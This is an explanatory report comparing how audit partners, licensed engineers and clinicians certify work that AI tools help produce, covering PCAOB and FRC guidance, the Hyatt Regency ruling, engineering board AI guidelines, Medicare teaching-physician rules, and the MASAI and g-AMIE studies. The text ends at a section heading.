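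Four people may have reviewed the revenue work, but their checks are not independent. Each reviewer usually sees less of the original evidence than the one before, so later reviewers are better placed to catch a bad argument than a missing fact. If the junior auditor overlooks a side letter that lets a customer cancel, and records that the contract had no unusual terms, the manager can't tell from the write-up that anything is missing. An AI summary that leaves out the side letter would cause the same problem.

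### What the partner may assign

Two US standards set out most of the partner's duties. AS 1000, which covers auditors' general responsibilities, applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024. The SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, approved it partly because it would clarify engagement partners' responsibilities. AS 1201, which covers supervision, makes the partner responsible for the whole engagement but allows experienced team members to help supervise the others. Supervisors must tell staff what to do, have them report significant problems, and review whether their work supports their conclusions. Riskier work and less experienced staff need closer supervision. Together, the standards require the partner to determine that the important judgments behind the opinion are sound and supported by enough evidence.

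The UK standard, ISA (UK) 220, is unusually precise about what the partner may delegate. When it requires the partner to "take responsibility for" something, the partner may assign the work to suitable team members. The partner must personally do anything else the standard requires of the partner, although others may supply information.

| Task under ISA (UK) 220 | May the partner assign it? |
|---|---|
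| Testing transactions and gathering other evidence | Yes |
| Day-to-day supervision and detailed review | Yes, to suitably experienced team members |
| Reviewing the documents on significant matters and judgments | No |
| Determining that there is enough evidence for the report | No |
| Reviewing the financial statements and the draft audit report | No |
| Engagement quality review | Someone outside the team must do it |

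An audit partner must therefore make the final judgment personally, as lawyers had to in *Pavelic*, and must do a small amount of the checking. The partner can delegate the rest. A partner may sign without ever having looked at an ordinary sales invoice, but must first have read the papers on the disputed three-year contract.

These rules allow delegation to people. ISA (UK) 220 defines the engagement team as partners, staff and other individuals, and treats software as a resource that the team uses. So a partner can't assign a task to an AI agent as the standard lets them assign one to a junior auditor. Someone on the team has to use the tool and answer for how they used it. This probably matters little while an auditor runs one tool on one set of contracts, but it will matter more if a single junior auditor is nominally using 50 agents.

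### What the US has issued on technology and AI

The PCAOB has amended its standards to address technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to examine a company's electronic data. The amendments apply in full to audits for calendar year 2026, according to *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*, a guide from CalCPA, California's society of accountants.

One amendment, to the standard on audit evidence (AS 1105), concerns electronic information that a company receives from outsiders and passes to its auditor. The company could alter a bank statement, for example, before passing it on. According to the PCAOB, the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either the information or the company's controls over it. The amendment lets the auditor decide how much to test. Another amendment, to AS 2301, applies when an auditor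 uses software to pick out items for detailed testing. The auditor must investigate whether those items point to misstatements or weak controls.

Neither amendment is specific to AI, and the PCAOB has issued no auditing standard that is. Its *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) describes how firms were using generative AI, but it is a report on conversations with firms and companies. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that board member Christina Ho said in November 2025 that the regulator had fallen behind and that firms needed clear guidance. A year later, the agenda in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed staff guidance on "super intelligence", apparently its new term for AI, as still to be developed. The guidance would cover use by both companies and auditors.

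The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has also addressed the subject. Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that on December 3 Hohl published a statement subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold". The statement is not an auditing standard. For US auditors in general, the most detailed recent help may come from their professional body, the American Institute of CPAs. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a practice aid that covers AI in companies' financial reporting and in audit work.

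According to CalCPA, firms have assumed that existing standards permit AI, but the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this. CalCPA's guide also describes inspection findings against firms that used AI to pick out suspicious accounting entries without recording how they calibrated the tool, what data it used or how they dealt with false alarms. The missing records were a deficiency whether or not the tool's output was correct. But one PCAOB board member has warned that if inspectors demand too much paperwork about AI models, an AI-assisted test could cost more to defend than the manual sampling it replaces. Firms might then keep a weaker test because it is easier to document.

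### The FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI

The UK regulator, the FRC, has been much more specific. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) is for the technical teams that build AI tools inside audit firms, and covers both generative AI and AI agents. It leaves a lot to professional judgment, but explains what that judgment should be about.

The FRC divides the risks to audit quality into three kinds. The most familiar is deficient output, where the tool gets something wrong. A language model may invent, omit or distort information, reason badly or contradict itself. Small errors can grow as output passes from one component to another, and an auditor can cause an error by giving the tool last year's memo when the facts have changed.

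An auditor can misuse a tool's output even when the output is correct. In the FRC's example, a tool finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts. The auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contracts, and so never looks for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

The remaining risk is non-compliant methodology, where the tool works and the auditor follows the firm's instructions, but those instructions produce an audit that falls short of the standards. An AI tool might examine all 20,000 of a company's contracts where people would have tested 60, but it may establish much less about each contract than a person would. A firm that overestimates this evidence because it covers every contract might cut other tests it still needs. A more accurate AI tool would reduce deficient output but would not prevent either of the other problems.

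The FRC describes four ways to reduce the risk of deficient output. One is system design, which includes splitting a large task into smaller ones, making the tool cite its sources, having a second model review the first, and using ordinary software to check that answers follow set rules. The next is what the FRC calls certification, in which the firm tests and approves a tool for a particular use. This is separate from the signer's own duty to certify. Testers should try ordinary cases, unusual ones and ones likely to expose known weaknesses, and the firm may need to certify the tool again after an update.

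Staff education and governance covers training and the rules for when and how auditors may use the tool. A firm might require prompts that specialists have written and tested. Human review comes last. The reviewer needs enough expertise to recognise an error, and may have to form an independent view before comparing it with the tool's. If the tool has listed possible risks in the accounts, for example, the reviewer could draw up their own list first. This is a good way to catch omissions, but it uses up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

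A firm combines these measures to reach what the FRC calls appropriate confidence in the output. The appropriate level depends on how the auditor will use the output. If a tool does very well in testing and staff know how to use it, the firm may reasonably require less human review. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing is a weaker guide to how the tool will perform, and they may need to review more.

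The FRC accepts that a firm may sometimes tolerate a higher risk of faulty output. An AI procedure that detects far more problems than the alternative when it works may leave a lower overall risk of a wrong audit opinion, even though it occasionally fails. Under *Noland*, lawyers cannot make this trade-off. Courts can apply the stricter rule partly because a brief has dozens of citations, not millions.

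### A worked example: choosing contracts to test

The FRC shows how this could work for a tool that helps auditors examine revenue. Auditors often test the contracts most likely to contain a mistake, and in this example AI chooses them:

1. Software divides the uploaded contracts into labelled passages, so that the tool can cite them.
2. A language model extracts passages that may indicate risk, following a prompt that specialists wrote in advance.
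3. The tool records clear-cut indicators, such as a refund clause or an unusually long contract.
4. The model evaluates indicators that need judgment, such as whether control of a product passes to the customer over time. If it is unsure about an extraction or an evaluation, it asks the auditor.
5. A calculator combines the indicators into a risk score for each contract.
6. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold, and can see which indicators raised its score.

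Suppose a contract gets 2 points for a refund clause, 1 for being long and 4 for a doubtful variable payment, and the threshold for testing is 5. A contract with all three scores 7, so the auditor tests it. If the model fails to flag the payment, the contract scores only 3 and is left out of the sample.

Nobody would routinely catch that mistake. The firm's method requires auditors only to consider whether the tool's output as a whole fits what they know about the company, not to review how it classified each contract. The firm therefore depends heavily on how the tool performed in testing. To work out how good the tool's selection must be, the firm decides how much assurance it needs about revenue and allows for what its other procedures will provide. It can lower the threshold to catch more of the risky contracts, but then it must test more contracts overall.

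Testing only the selected contracts will not reveal risky ones that the tool missed, just as errors can go unnoticed in citations that an AI verifier passes. The FRC expects auditors to stay alert for signs of trouble among the unselected contracts. Testing a few low-scoring contracts at random would be a more direct safeguard. The example omits this step, although other work on revenue might cover some of those contracts.

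The FRC's other example differs because the human duty in it depends on what AI could do in early 2026. A tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, and an auditor must still read the minutes. The imaginary firm considered building a more complex tool that might have made this unnecessary, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough. A firm could therefore drop the duty later if its tests supported doing so.

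In both examples, the audit file records how the team used the tool, while the firm keeps most of the other documentation centrally. The signing partner relies on colleagues who may never have worked on that audit. ISA (UK) 220 ordinarily allows teams to depend on the firm's procedures unless they have reason to doubt them. A careful partner should still ask what kinds of contract the technical team tested the tool on and what its catch rate was, because good results on retail contracts may not carry over to an insurer's.

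### Did AI improve EY's audits?

EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, has linked a sharp improvement in its US inspection results to technology, including AI. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) found serious deficiencies in 3 of the 64 audits reviewed (5%), meaning that EY lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it issued the audit report. That was down from 18 of 64 (28%) in the 2024 inspection and 22 of 59 (37%) the year before.

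EY told CFO Dive that the improvement in its 2025 inspection results was the "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including "expanded use of AI". The firm began introducing generative and agentic AI only in 2026, so the AI it credited was of older kinds. EY also cut unnecessary audit steps, concentrated on key risks, and spent more on training and pay. Bloomberg Tax's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains* describes a standardisation effort lasting several years. The $1 billion programme had little time to have such a large effect, because it started in 2024 and most of the inspected audits were of fiscal years ending in 2024.

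Across all four big firms, the rate fell from 20% to 8% in a year, and Deloitte matched EY's 5%. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) that the regulator may have become more lenient. The SEC had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The four inspection reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings, though he admits this is speculation about a confidential process.

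Chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall in EY's deficiency rate. Kramer puts the odds of random variation producing it at 1 in 6,000, though inspectors pick most audits because they look risky, and the PCAOB warns against assuming that results are comparable between years. Nearly all of EY's improvement was in those riskier audits, where deficiencies fell from 17 of 48 to 3 of 48. Inspectors may have chosen easier audits in 2025, but a simple shift toward easier subjects doesn't explain much, because they examined revenue about as often as before (42 audits, against 44) and found one deficient audit there instead of nine. Either EY's work improved a good deal or the regulator became less willing to fault it, and quite possibly both. The figures don't separate the effect of AI from that of simpler procedures and better-trained staff.

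## What an engineer's seal certifies

In the US, state boards license engineers, who put a personal seal on drawings and calculations for buildings, bridges and water systems. By sealing a document, an engineer certifies that they were in responsible charge of the work, meaning that they directly controlled and personally supervised it. Unlike an auditor, who examines accounts that somebody else has prepared, the engineer must have directed the work.

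An engineer who was not in responsible charge may not seal the work, even if the design is sound. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), calls for the engineer to take an active part "from conception to completion". Reviewing finished drawings is not enough. A lawyer could properly sign a stranger's brief after reading every case it cites, but an engineer who sealed a stranger's bridge design would break the rule, however careful the review. An engineer therefore could not seal a design that an AI had produced alone, even if a perfect AI verifier had checked it. One reason for the rule is that a finished drawing shows the size of a beam but does not show whether the designer forgot a load.

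The standard for responsible charge varies by state. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge*, it is enough that the engineer "makes or reviews and approves" the engineering decisions. North Carolina's rule is stricter, according to Tripp (2024) in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*. Engineers there must have authority over the work while it is in progress, know its limits and special requirements, be able to answer detailed questions about the decisions, and accept full responsibility. They bear the burden of proof, so they must keep records showing that they met these requirements. Until May 2024 they could be in responsible charge only of their own employees' work, but the rule now also covers work by subcontractors.

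Tripp, the board's lawyer, also reprints a ten-question test of responsible charge. Some questions suit AI quite well, such as whether the engineer knows the "performance capabilities and methods" of whoever did the work. Others make little sense for a commercial AI model, such as whether the engineer trained whoever did the work.

### The Hyatt Regency ruling

The classic ruling on an engineer's seal is *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*. It followed an accident in July 1981, when two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. Judge Smith (1988) described how the engineers had approved a fatal change without checking it.

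The walkways hung from the atrium roof, one directly above the other. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof down through both, so each walkway's connections to the rods carried only that walkway. The steel fabricator, Havens, had trouble making this and proposed two sets of rods. One set would hang the upper walkway from the roof, and the other would hang the lower walkway from the upper one, so the upper walkway's connections would carry the weight of both.

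Jack Gillum, the president of the engineering firm, had put his seal on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, who worked under him, ran the project. Duncan approved the change and assured an architect that it was safe, without doing the calculations needed to know whether it was. When a technician at the firm asked about the change, Duncan said two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". He later testified that he had expected Havens to design the connections. But his drawings looked like a finished design, and Havens had treated them as one.

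The firm missed another chance to find the error. After the atrium roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid the engineers to check the whole atrium. They checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

The state board revoked both men's registrations and the firm's certificate, and the court upheld the revocations. It reversed one finding against Gillum, about the atrium check, because the board had not charged him with it. Gillum argued that he could not be held responsible for drawings by another company's employees, over whom he had no authority. Both men argued that engineers customarily left such connections to fabricators, but the court held that custom was no defence. Missouri's statute made an engineer responsible for the whole project unless he expressly disclaimed part of it, and the court called this "a non-delegable duty of responsibility".

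Liability was the main thing Gillum could not delegate. Other people could do the design work, but he would answer for any mistakes. The commission that heard the evidence faulted him for failing to review a drawing himself "or assure that someone had". He did not have to repeat Duncan's calculations, but he had to make sure that somebody had done them.

The board could have disciplined the two men even if the walkways had never fallen. The court found that the breach was their approval of a defective design, so the board did not have to prove that the breach caused the collapse.

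### North Carolina's guidelines on AI

Applied to AI, the reasoning in *Duncan* would let a tool design a connection as long as a competent person checked it and the sealing engineer answered for it. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, goes considerably further. The board approved the guidelines in July 2025. An engineer who uses AI must:

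- exercise direct control, which includes supervising the work in progress and being able to change or reject it
- oversee all data inputs, using only data that a licensed person has verified as accurate and complete
- keep full records of inputs, outputs, calculations, processing methods, assessments of the AI tool and the steps taken to validate its results
- "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program"

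The first item mostly restates the existing rule, but the last is new. The 2024 rule, as Tripp describes it, only requires engineers to understand work that other people prepared for them well enough to answer questions about it, not to be able to reproduce it. So North Carolina holds an engineer to a higher standard for an AI's calculation than for a junior colleague's.

The wording requires engineers to be *capable* of reproducing the output without AI, but they do not have to do so every time. They could also use conventional software instead of working by hand.

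### Independent checks instead of reproduction

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards, adopted a less demanding standard the same year. Position statement 6.10 in its *Policy Manual* (2025) calls for "independent checks to confirm accuracy and reliability" before anyone uses an AI's output. Someone could meet this standard by showing that a design is safe, even if they couldn't produce the same design themselves.

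The statement has no legal force of its own. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed it on to licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. The board said it did so because of a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses.

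In its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), PEGNL, the engineering regulator in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, tells engineers to check a tool by testing it on problems with known answers, varying the inputs to see how the results change, and looking for cases where it fails. If they can't inspect a tool's internal logic, as with most language models, they must add more human review.

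| | North Carolina | NCEES 6.10 | Newfoundland and Labrador |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | Understand its limits and record assessments of it | Understand its capabilities and limits | Test it on problems with known answers |
| The inputs | Verify all data given to the AI | Document data sources and assumptions | Evaluate data quality and document sources |
| The output | Be able to reproduce it without AI | Check it independently | Verify it independently, with more review if the tool's logic is hidden |
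| Legal status | Guidelines interpreting a binding rule | Position statement | Guideline, and ignoring it could lead to discipline |

Newfoundland's guideline allows engineers to verify outputs by "traditional methods or professional judgment". This wording is weak because an engineer in a hurry might glance at a drawing and claim to have exercised judgment. The guideline gives a better example of proper use, in which an engineer has AI optimise a structural design, then manually verifies the result against building codes.

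### Ethics case 24-2

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (case 24-2) contrasts a careful check with a cursory one by the same person. Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had relied on a mentor to review reports, but the mentor had retired. A client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant and designs for infrastructure changes at the site, and Engineer A used AI to draft both.

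Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gave the designs only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions in the designs and noticed that they lacked safety features required by local regulations. An engineer skimming a tidy drawing can easily overlook such omissions.

NSPE's ethics board reached three conclusions. Using AI for the report was partly ethical, because Engineer A was competent and had verified the text, and partly unethical, because Engineer A had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations. Using the design tool was not wrong in itself, but Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge before sealing the result. Engineer A had no duty to disclose the use of AI unless the contract required it, though the board encouraged engineers to consider doing so when AI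 plays a significant part. (Newfoundland's guideline makes disclosure mandatory when AI materially influences the work.)

The decision about the report is a little hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition of responsible charge, since Engineer A reviewed a draft that the AI had already written. The board's comparison of the AI to an intern helps, because the board expects an engineer to set guidelines and constraints for the AI, challenge its recommendations and understand the results. An AI may finish a design in minutes, leaving hardly any work in progress to supervise, so most of the engineer's control has to come from how they define the problem and how rigorously they question the answer.

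### Could an engineer redo the work?

North Carolina's reproduction requirement is easy to meet for a calculation like the one Duncan skipped. The two Hyatt walkways together weighed 142,000 pounds, or about 71,000 each. If six connections share one walkway equally, each carries about 11,800 pounds when the walkway is empty. With the second set of rods, each upper connection also carries a share of the lower walkway, so its load doubles to about 23,700 pounds.

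Federal investigators found that the original connections had only 60% of the capacity the building code required. Doubling the load should cut that to about 30%, and the investigators put the connections as built at 31%. Duncan could have estimated the effect of the change by hand in a few minutes.

Suppose an AI tool designs a steel frame with 400 members, choosing each from 30 standard sizes. It tries 200,000 arrangements and returns the lightest one that passes its tests. An engineer who needed a day to analyse each arrangement with ordinary software would take 800 working years to repeat the search. But the engineer can check the chosen frame by analysing it once and comparing each member with the code. At five minutes a member, the comparison takes about 33 hours.

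Whether this engineer satisfies North Carolina's requirement depends on what counts as the output. If the output is the exact set of 400 sizes, nobody could reproduce it in a reasonable time, and the engineer is not allowed to seal the frame. If it is the finding that this frame can carry its loads, the engineer can reproduce it in a week. The second reading makes more sense for public safety, because a mistake about the frame's strength could kill people, while a mistake in the search for the lightest frame may mean the owner buys more steel than necessary.

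The engineer must still check the chosen frame carefully, because optimisation removes spare strength wherever the tool's tests allow it. If someone left drifting snow out of the tool's list of loads, the frame may have little spare strength to carry it. An engineer who checks the frame against the same list will repeat the mistake, so they should write their own list first.

### How engineers came to rely on finite element software

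Engineers already depend on calculations that nobody could redo by hand. Finite element software divides a structure into many small pieces, sets up equations for how each one deforms under load, and solves them all together. There may be hundreds of thousands of equations. The method is now so ordinary that NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists it among the courses that could count towards a structural engineer's education.

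Engineers justify this reliance partly by testing programs on benchmark problems whose answers they know from theory or experiment. They also learn each program's limits. For example, a model in which steel always springs back after bending will give wrong results once the steel has permanently bent.

Engineers also check a particular structure with simplified hand calculations. For example, a beam 10 metres long, resting on a support at each end and carrying 20 kilonewtons per metre, has a total load of 200 kilonewtons, so the supports must together push back with 200. The greatest bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam, is the load per metre times the length squared, divided by 8, or 250 kilonewton-metres. If the software gives 25, someone has probably misplaced a decimal point. This check catches large mistakes with little work, but it can't reproduce the detailed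 stresses around a bolt hole.

Reliance on such software has sometimes led to structural failures. In 1991 the concrete base of the Sleipner A oil platform sank in a Norwegian fjord after a crude finite element model seriously underestimated the forces in some of the base's walls.

NSPE's ethics board treated earlier software in much the same way. In 1990 it allowed engineers to seal documents prepared with computer-aided design, but warned that the software could become a "crutch or substitute for judgement". The board later considered a CD-ROM advertised with the promise that people who had never designed a highway could do so by clicking a mouse. It found it unethical for an engineer with no experience of such work to offer design services because they had the disc.

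The precedent supports some uses of AI better than others. Finite element programs solve known equations and normally give the same output for the same input, so success on a benchmark is good evidence about similar structures. A language model may solve a benchmark problem and then fail on one that looks almost identical. An engineer who uses AI to propose a frame and conventional software to analyse it still relies on methods the profession has tested for decades. If a language model also does the analysis, the engineer has much less evidence that the results are correct.

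### Is the strict rule justified?

The best argument for North Carolina's rule starts from the people underneath the structure. Someone crossing a hotel lobby can't inspect the steel overhead and has no opposing counsel to do it for them. Mistakes can also stay hidden for a long time. The Hyatt walkways fell about a year after the building was finished, and a third walkway that did not fall had a "high probability" of failing during the building's life. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) adds that AI "cannot be held accountable". If only the engineer can be held accountable, it seems reasonable to require that they understand the work well enough to do it themselves. A board can test this fairly easily by asking them to redo a calculation.

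The best argument against the rule comes from the same disaster. Duncan was capable of calculating the load on the upper connections, so he would have met a requirement to be able to reproduce the calculation, but he failed to do it. NCEES's standard, which looks weaker on paper, would have required him to actually check. The reproduction requirement could also keep engineers from using designs that are safer than their own, such as a frame that an AI had tested against thousands of combinations of wind, snow and earthquake that no design office would have time to try.

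The second argument is stronger, at least where an engineer can check a design without repeating the search that found it. A better rule would require the engineer to verify without AI, using their own list of loads, that the final design is safe, and to keep the calculations. North Carolina's board has not said which reading of "output" it intends, so an engineer there would be wise to ask before sealing an AI-optimised frame.

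## What a clinician's countersignature certifies

Clinicians often vouch for things that nobody can check later, such as how tender a patient's abdomen was on a particular morning, whereas an engineer can analyse a steel frame again before sealing the design. For some of this clinical work, US rules require the signer to have been in the room.

A countersignature is a second signature, with which a senior clinician takes responsibility for something a colleague did or wrote. The signature alone doesn't show whether the senior clinician also examined the patient, read the note and agreed with it, or was only available if needed.

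### Medicare's teaching-physician rule

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Physician fee schedule payment for services of teaching physicians* (2011) allows it to pay a senior doctor's fee for care that a resident (a doctor in training) largely provided, but only if the senior doctor was present during the "key portion" of the service. A senior doctor who was absent may still supervise the resident and countersign the note, but generally can't bill Medicare for the visit. Falsely claiming to have been present can amount to fraud.

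The doctor's in-person duties depend on the service. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) also contains exceptions, including one for visits to certain primary care clinics.

| Service | What the teaching physician must do | What the resident may do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery and other complex procedures | Be present for all critical portions, and immediately available throughout | Open and close the surgical field |
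| Procedures through an endoscope | Be present for the entire viewing | Work before the scope goes in and after it comes out |
| Most consultations | Be present for the key portion and take part in managing the patient | The rest of the visit, and most of the note |
| Simpler visits in certain primary care clinics | Stay close by, supervise no more than four residents, and review each case during or just after the visit | The whole visit |
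| Interpreting a scan | Review the images and the resident's interpretation | The first reading and the draft report |

The teaching physician decides which portion is key, according to a 2025 compliance guide from UBMD, a group of medical practices in Buffalo, New York. This is sensible because the dangerous moment in an operation differs from patient to patient, but it also lets signers narrow their own duty.

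The medical record must then show what the physician did. *Teaching Physicians*, guidance from the Medicare claims processor Palmetto GBA, calls for the record to identify the service, the physician's part in it, and whether the physician was physically present. The physician need not write all of this. CodingIntel's *CMS policy update* explains that notes by residents or nurses can now establish that the physician attended a visit. A nurse's note that the physician was present is arguably better evidence than the physician's own note.

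Doctors often write these entries with macros, which are commands that insert a ready-made sentence. The University of Virginia (2024) offers one that reads "I provided general supervision and was available during the care of this patient". Doctors can use another to state that they "reviewed or discussed" the resident's findings and agree with the plan. The first makes the doctor's limited role clear. The second doesn't show whether the doctor spent an hour with the patient's chart or a minute talking in the corridor.

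The American College of Emergency Physicians' *Teaching Physician Guidelines FAQ* accepts macros under certain conditions. Medicare requires either the resident or the teaching physician to add details specific to the patient, so they cannot both rely on macros alone. That requirement worked reasonably well when a person had to write the details. An AI can now write a plausible paragraph about the patient for both doctors, so specific details no longer show that either of them thought about the case.

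### Scans and AI-drafted notes

A teaching physician has less need to be present when a resident reads a scan, because the images remain available afterward. But Medicare's claims manual requires the physician to look at the images as well as the report, and Medicare does not pay a physician who only countersigns. The physician must make the final judgment and do part of the checking personally.

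Software could make this checking quicker. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, propose a system in which AI helps to draft a report and links its findings to the images and measurements behind them. A radiologist who reads that a nodule measures 7 mm could open the measurement and see which part of the image it came from before editing and signing the report. Kazemzadeh and Naderi work for a company, Xylemed, and present a design without results from patients. The links would help less with errors of omission, because the report would contain no link for a tumour that was missed. Kazemzadeh and Naderi acknowledge that a normal finding may not correspond to any particular object in the image.

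AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note. The clinician who signs it is better placed to catch mistakes because they were there and can compare the draft with what they remember. The software writes the note, but the clinician still examines the patient and makes the decisions. This check is weaker if the clinician leaves 20 notes to sign at the end of the day. Automation bias, which experiments have found among clinicians, can also weaken it.

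### Cervical screening: a duty with a number in it

The US rules on cervical screening limit how fast a person may work, which few certification duties do. A screener, usually a trained technologist, examines cervical cells under a microscope for the few that may be cancerous or precancerous. Congress called for limits in 1988, after newspaper reports that some laboratories paid screeners by the slide and gave them far too many.

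Under the federal regulation, reproduced on OMB.report, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours. A screener must spread 100 slides over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes each, and someone who screens for only four hours may examine at most 50. The limit applies to the person, so a screener who has examined 100 slides at one laboratory can't examine more at another within the same 24 hours.

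Laboratories may not use 100 slides as a target. A technical supervisor, usually a pathologist, sets each screener's limit based on their performance and reassesses it at least every six months. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, has proposed standards that would allow no more than 80 cervical slides a day.

The regulation requires a technical supervisor to confirm any slide that a screener thinks shows cancer or a possible precursor, and the signature on the report must reflect that review. Most negative results need no second review, but the laboratory must have a qualified person rescreen at least 10% of the cases its screeners call negative, including some from women at higher risk, before it reports those results. If a woman is found to have a serious abnormality, the laboratory must also re-examine any negative slides it still has from her previous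 five years.

Rescreening 10% of negatives helps a laboratory judge its screeners, but does little for women whose slides aren't rescreened. Suppose a screener misses four abnormal slides in a month. If the laboratory rescreens a purely random tenth of the negatives, it has about a two-in-three chance of finding none of them. Including more slides from high-risk women somewhat improves the odds of finding at least one.

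Some imaging systems scan the whole slide and select the fields of view most likely to contain abnormal cells. The screener examines those fields and may report the slide as negative if they all look normal. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains that a slide reviewed this way counts as half a slide towards the daily limit. If anything looks abnormal, the screener must examine the whole slide, which then counts as one and a half. A screener who reviews 120 slides with such a system and has to examine 20 of them in full has used 80 slides of the limit (100 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5).

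This is a reasonable measure of the screener's effort, but it doesn't measure how well the computer searched. The screener may never see abnormal cells if the computer fails to select the field containing them. Screeners using these systems still judge the cells they see, but they leave much of the search to the computer.

### MASAI: one reader instead of two

In Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, the MASAI trial tested another division of work between people and machines. It randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, then followed them long enough to learn what the readers had missed. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 women were in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group, all screened between April 2021 and December 2022.

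An AI product called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the standard group. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports a 44% reduction in workload and 29% more cancers detected, with no increase in false positives. The article's headline is misleading, since the AI group had slightly fewer interval cancers.

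Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a screening missed them, either before the next screening or within two years of the last. Until 2026 it was unclear whether using a single reader had led to more of them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported that it had not in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

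ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference as a 12% reduction, but it amounts to 11 women and could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set out to check that AI-supported screening was not much worse, and the trial supports that more modest conclusion.

Because missed cancers are usually found eventually, the researchers could calculate a catch rate, which is impossible for most kinds of professional checking. The AI group had 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers, so its catch rate was 338 ÷ 420, or 80.5%. In the standard group it was 262 ÷ 355, or 73.8%. Based on figures reported by epocrates, a medical reference service, the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

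The higher catch rate probably overstates the benefit. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have turned up at the next screening or never have caused harm.

A radiologist still read every scan in MASAI, and people decided which women to recall. The AI replaced only the second reader, and only for scans below the top risk score. The trial is good evidence for that arrangement, but it doesn't show that radiologists could safely leave the low-risk scans to the AI. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the scans, and the trial can't separate the effect of those marks from that of the triage, so a hospital that adopted only the triage might not get the same results.

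### g-AMIE: approving a consultation afterwards

A radiologist can look at the same images as the AI, but a physician who approves a consultation that an AI conducted has only a record of the conversation and the AI's account of it.

Google researchers tested this arrangement in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). Their system, g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text but is not allowed to give individual medical advice. It then summarises the case and proposes a diagnosis and a management plan. A primary care physician later reviews this material, changes it where necessary, and decides whether to authorise it. A patient can therefore start the interview without waiting for a physician to be free.

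In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, the researchers compared g-AMIE with a group of primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups worked under the same restriction on giving advice as g-AMIE, and other physicians reviewed the work of all three. g-AMIE did better than either human group at taking histories, summarising cases and proposing diagnoses and plans, and the decisions after review were also better. Overseeing g-AMIE took physicians less time than conducting whole consultations had taken in earlier research.

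The comparison was somewhat unfair to the clinicians, as the researchers acknowledge. Doctors rarely interview patients by typing, and they are almost never forbidden to advise them. The study shows that, in simulated cases, a physician can review AI consultations efficiently and make good decisions. It is much weaker evidence that g-AMIE would beat doctors working in their usual way.

In this design, the physician hands over the interview and the first attempt at a diagnosis but keeps the final judgment. For most visits, Medicare would not pay a teaching physician who supervised a resident this way, because the physician misses the key portion. The nearest equivalent is the exception for primary care clinics, where the physician reviews the case during the visit or just after it. The timing can matter because a reviewer who notices that nobody asked about chest pain can easily ask a patient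 who is still in the building, but may have trouble reaching one who logged off hours ago.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

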